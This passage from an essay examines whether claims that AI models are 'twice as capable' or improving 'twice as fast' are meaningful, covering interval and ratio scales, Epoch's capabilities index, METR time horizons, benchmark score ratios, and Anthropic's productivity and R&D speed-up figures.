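where x is the demand, θ the ability and k the steepness. Doubling the demand gives k(θ − 2x), which is half of k(θ − x) only if x = θ/3. For a model with an ability of 9, going from level 3 to level 6 does halve the log odds, from 6k to 3k. For a model with an ability of 6, the log odds go from 3k to zero, and for one with an ability of 4.3 they go from 1.3k to −1.7k.

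If a model's log odds of success always halved when demand doubled, they would have the form c/x. If c were positive, they would always be above zero, so the model would succeed more than half the time on even the hardest questions and would have no ability level in the paper's sense. It would make more sense for the *odds* to halve. The odds could then equal θ/x, which is the Bradley–Terry model with questions as the opponents. Researchers could test that curve, though the exponent would still be a matter of choice. Zhou and colleagues fitted a different curve.

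A good fit to the logistic curve supports an interval scale, because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and demand. If we add 10 to every ability and every demand, the predictions stay the same, but levels 3 and 6 become 13 and 16, so the second is no longer twice the first. The zero must therefore come from the rubrics, and the test questions cannot confirm it, since none of them has zero demand on every scale. Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This rules out negative abilities by definition and makes the ratio between two abilities depend on where the zero is.

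The spacing of the levels comes from a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. Everyone can answer at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. Each step makes success ten times rarer, which is a reasonable meaning for "equal steps". But if demand is the logarithm of this rarity, it is zero at level 1, and level 5, not level 6, has twice the demand of level 3. The Volume scale is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so its ratios depend on the unit of time, just as the ratios in Altman's rule depend on the unit of resources.

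The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict which questions a model will answer correctly, especially on unfamiliar tasks, where they did better than the rival methods in the study. This does not show whether the ratios between levels are meaningful, because the main predictor was a random forest, a program that repeatedly sorts questions by whether a rating is above or below some cut-off. It would make the same predictions if the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Like Stevens's loudness scale, the demand scales have ratios because the researchers intended them to.

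### Why the absence is not a proof

Under Campbell's distinction between fundamental and derived magnitudes, the discovery of a new operation can make a derived magnitude fundamental. Reese expected some magnitudes that nobody could yet measure to become measurable in this way, once an ingenious experimenter found the right operation, and others to lose their status. Even the British committee reported that some of its members, perhaps all, might change their minds given new facts, but only facts that no experimental method then in general use could establish.

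Reese's example of inductance, a property of electrical coils, shows how a failed operation can mislead. If two coils are close together and connected in series, their combined inductance is L₁ + L₂ + 2M or L₁ + L₂ − 2M, depending on which way round they are connected. M measures how strongly each coil's magnetic field affects the other. Two coils of 10 units each, with an M of 3, have a combined inductance of 26 or 14. Far enough apart, they have an M of practically zero and a total of 20. Someone who had tried only neighbouring coils would find that their inductances did not add, but would be wrong to conclude that no operation could add them. Shared errors interfere with voting in a somewhat similar way, although voting would not be additive even without them.

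Some ways of joining AI systems can be proved to fail. Averaging a model's weights with themselves always returns the same model, and no additive score for pooled sets of solved tasks can also rank systems by how many tasks they solve. But each proof covers only one operation, and no proof could rule out every operation, because it is easy to define one that adds. Given any list of scores, we could define joining a system that scores 3 to one that scores 4 as picking out a system that scores 7. As long as there is a system for every score, this operation meets all the conditions, but only because we used the scores to define it. To measure capability as we measure length, we would need a procedure that we can carry out on two systems without knowing their scores, and that then turns out to meet the conditions. Nobody has found one, and only further experiments can show whether one exists.

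## What claims of "twice as capable" can mean

People who follow AI often describe its progress in multiples, although nobody has found a way of joining systems that adds their capability. Such a claim may still be true as a ratio of some other quantity. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives an example from European rules on sparkling wine. An "extra brut" may contain up to 6 grams of sugar per litre, and a "brut" just under 12. These labels are ranked categories that could be numbered 6 and 12 or, equally well, 36 and 144, so they alone give no meaning to "brut may be twice as sweet". But someone who says this probably means grams of sugar, which do have ratios. Many claims about AI likewise need to be restated in terms of a quantity that has ratios.

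### Code, productivity and hours

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Lines of code can be counted, so this is a true ratio. But the count does not measure quality, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In an analysis on METR's website (2026), Thomas Kwa asked how much extra research eight times as much code implied. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that their output is proportional to √(code × other work), a case of the Cobb–Douglas formula that economists use for combining inputs. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even code that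 took no time to write could only double the output, because the other work would take up all the researchers' time.

Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic had put the speed-up of the whole company's research "well short of" twofold when it described its model Claude Mythos. The gain from one company's use of AI can thus be eightfold, nearly threefold or less than twofold, depending on what one measures.

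Anthropic's staff have given higher figures. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If usefulness means total output, with "no help" counting as 1, the two models raise output to 6 and 12, and the newer one is twice as useful. If it means added output, with "no help" counting as 0, they add 5 and 11, a ratio of 2.2.

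The ratings themselves are also doubtful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not equal the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives such multiples a more exact meaning. AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having everyone work four hours for every hour they work now, at full energy but without AI. Hours can be added, so this definition gives a ratio scale for how useful AI is to that company. According to the post, a true fourfold gain is very unlikely.

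Some multiples compare models directly. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. This doubling is in the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4 on several measures

A benchmark becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right, which often happens within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model m has a capability C_m, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The model's expected score, as a share between 0 and 1, is

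1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope measures how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Researchers can then compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

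The formula uses only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D). Adding 100 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The test results therefore don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Epoch AI, which calls the scale arbitrary, chooses both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 on this scale. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, GPT-4 would score 25.8, and GPT-5's score would be almost twice as high rather than a fifth higher. The table compares the two models on several scales, using the horizons that METR published in January 2026.

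| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 |
| The index minus 100 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 1.94 |
| The index minus 120 | 5.8 | 30.0 | 5.2 |
| 50% time horizon, in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 61 |
| Doublings of the horizon above one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Doublings of the horizon above one second | 7.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |

Only the ratio of 61 stays the same when the unit changes, and it is a ratio of task lengths. It is also sensitive to small errors in the short horizon. Understanding AI rounds the two figures to 4 minutes and 3 hours, which gives a ratio of 45.

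The index supports comparisons of the gaps between scores. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 4.2 points above GPT-4, so the upper gap is about 4.8 times the lower one, wherever Epoch puts the zero and whatever unit it uses. Epoch reports that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be 4.8 doublings, or a horizon about 29 times as long. METR's own figures give 5.9 doublings, so the conversion is only rough for this pair.

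Unlike a gap in Elo ratings, a gap in these points doesn't convert to a single odds ratio, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. If 5 points double the odds of a correct answer on one benchmark and 10 points double them on another, GPT-5's odds should be 29 times GPT-4's on the first and only 5 times on the second.

### From 90% to 95%

Even on a single benchmark, two models can be compared by more than one ratio. Suppose a new model scores 95% where its predecessor scored 90%, and each model's chance of success is the same from question to question.

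| Quantity | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 9 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Negative log failure rate | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| Questions in a row with an even chance of no mistake | 6.6 | 13.5 | 2.05 |

All five rows are correct, and each could matter to somebody. A company that pays a person to correct every mistake will halve that bill. If a perfect checker is available, one attempt by the newer model is worth 1.3 attempts by the older one. Someone who needs a long run of answers without a mistake can get a run about twice as long.

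Near the bottom of a benchmark, the score rises by a larger proportion than the errors fall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists scores of 8% for GPT-5 nano and 19% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini solved 2.4 times as many problems but made only 12% fewer errors, and its index value was 2% higher. Someone who wants to report a large improvement can therefore quote the fall in errors near the top of a benchmark and the rise in score near the bottom.

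A benchmark score of zero does not correspond to zero ability either. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing gives 25%. A model with 55% has 1.4 times the score of a model with 40%, but it is twice as far above guessing. Error rates have a similar problem. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, but the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, all of which both models answer correctly. Those answers are marked as errors, so the models' genuine error rates are 6% and 1%, which differ by a factor of six rather than two.

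The choice of scale can also change which differences are statistically significant. Ferrante and colleagues studied measures of how well search engines rank results, and most of these measures are not interval scales. They replaced the scores with equally spaced values and repeated the usual statistical tests. On average, this changed whether two systems differed significantly in about 25% of comparisons.

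### Improving twice as fast

"Improving twice as fast" needs fewer assumptions about the scale than "twice as capable". A rate of improvement is a difference divided by a time, and ratios of differences stay the same when the zero and the unit change, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a one-point gain must represent as much improvement near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

Epoch AI claims that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. A later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out. Models without this training gained 6 points a year, which makes the ratio 2.3.

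METR's horizons, on a logarithmic scale, show a speed-up of only 40%, beginning in October 2024. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon were both interval scales of the same attribute, they could differ only in their zero point and unit, so they would show the same proportional speed-up over the same period. Noise and different dates may explain some of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, but could not determine the exact rate.

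The intervals of Epoch's index depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve treats the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal. Statisticians also use another S-shaped curve, based on the logarithm of the negative log failure rate. On that curve, the same three steps measure 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36. Progress that is steady on the first curve would therefore slow down on the second, although both rank the models identically.

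Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of an easy benchmark may be in the middle of a harder one. The broad rise in the index would probably look similar with another curve. A change in the kind of benchmark is harder to correct for. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If recent models score far apart on a new benchmark, either the models differ greatly or the benchmark has a steep slope. The fitting procedure separates these explanations by assuming every benchmark follows the same type of curve.

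Conjoint measurement can establish an interval scale from rankings alone, but its simple form requires that a task that is harder for one model be harder for all. Epoch's formula breaks this rule whenever benchmarks have different slopes. If two benchmarks are equally difficult, models below that difficulty score lower on the steeper one, and models above it score higher. Equal slopes would remove the conflict, but the intervals would still measure the log odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not rise in step with what people mean by capability.

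### Anthropic's test of a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that depends on such a ratio. According to the paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The work of AI systems, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

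The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

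Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The evidence does not settle this, because 2 is well inside the confidence interval and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, whereas Anthropic's test uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If an index rose by 8 points a year in one period and by 15 in another, growth of 24 points a year would be three times the first rate but 1.6 times the second.

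METR also describes the result as roughly two years of historical progress in one. This wording avoids points but makes the same assumption about intervals, because it equates the rise from October 2025 to October 2026 with the rise from October 2023 to October 2025, which lies lower on the index. If a point higher on the index represented only 0.7 times as much improvement as a point lower down, the speed-up would be 1.3 instead of 1.9. METR says that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily verified results. The speed-up in scores is therefore better established than a doubling in the pace of capability improvement.

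### Money and narrower questions

Money has a real zero, and converting dollars into euros at a fixed rate preserves every ratio. It also measures something people already care about. Most people understand why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but the importance of a doubled benchmark score needs explaining. If AI transforms the world, the change should eventually show up in sales, wages or employment.

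According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Even for revenue, "how much faster was growth in 2026 than in 2024?" has several answers. The growth factor was 2.5 times as large, and the percentage increase (700% against 220%) was 3.2 times as large. Revenue doubled every 4 months instead of every 7, which is 1.8 times as fast.

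The total's growth rate can also rise when no company's does. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company has become a larger part of the total.

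But revenue is a poor measure of a model's capability. A company that sells the same model to twice as many customers at the same price doubles its revenue without improving the model, so revenue often measures quantity, as throughput does. Competition can also lower the price of a model that works as well as before. Todd accepts that price and value can differ, but expects competition from open-source models to keep price below value. The amount a customer would pay for an upgrade is a better measure, though it shows only what the upgrade is worth to that customer.

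A narrower question is often better. Someone worried about AI and computer security can count break-ins, look at what insurers charge to cover them, and test whether models find flaws that experts missed. These measures have different units, and people will disagree about how to weigh them. But people can find and correct errors in each one without first settling what capability in general is.

Loose multiples can still be useful. A diner who calls one chef twice as good as another conveys a large difference, and listeners understand it without a defined zero for cooking skill. People can also compare some gaps without numbers. Most would agree that a beginner at the piano is further from a professional than one professional is from another. A rough judgment of pace can also be enough to act on. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish,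 a co-founder of Anthropic, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much". He adds that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow.

This is a good defence of "twice" as a figure of speech, or as a warning level that a company fixes in advance on a named index, but it does not justify using "twice" in calculations. If three successive models are each "twice as good" as the last in the diner's sense, it does not follow that the third is eight times as good as the model before the first. Forecasts that extrapolate an acceleration also depend on the intervals, and Cotra herself calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year naive.

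Most loose claims lose little when the speaker names the quantity that changed. The left column gives shorthand versions rather than quotations.

| Loose version | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers are eight times as productive | They each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 |
| The newest internal model makes staff 12 times as productive | Staff who use it estimated this in informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence |
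| Claude Opus 4.6 is twice as capable as GPT-5.2 | METR's estimate of the software task length it completes half the time is about twice as long, with wide uncertainty |
| GPT-5 is 1.19 times as capable as GPT-4 | GPT-5 is 24.2 points higher on Epoch's index, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| A model with 95% is twice as good as one with 90% | It makes half as many errors on this benchmark |
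| Anthropic's AI is improving twice as fast | Scores on Anthropic's index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AI became eight times as powerful in a year | The combined revenue of leading AI companies was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026 |
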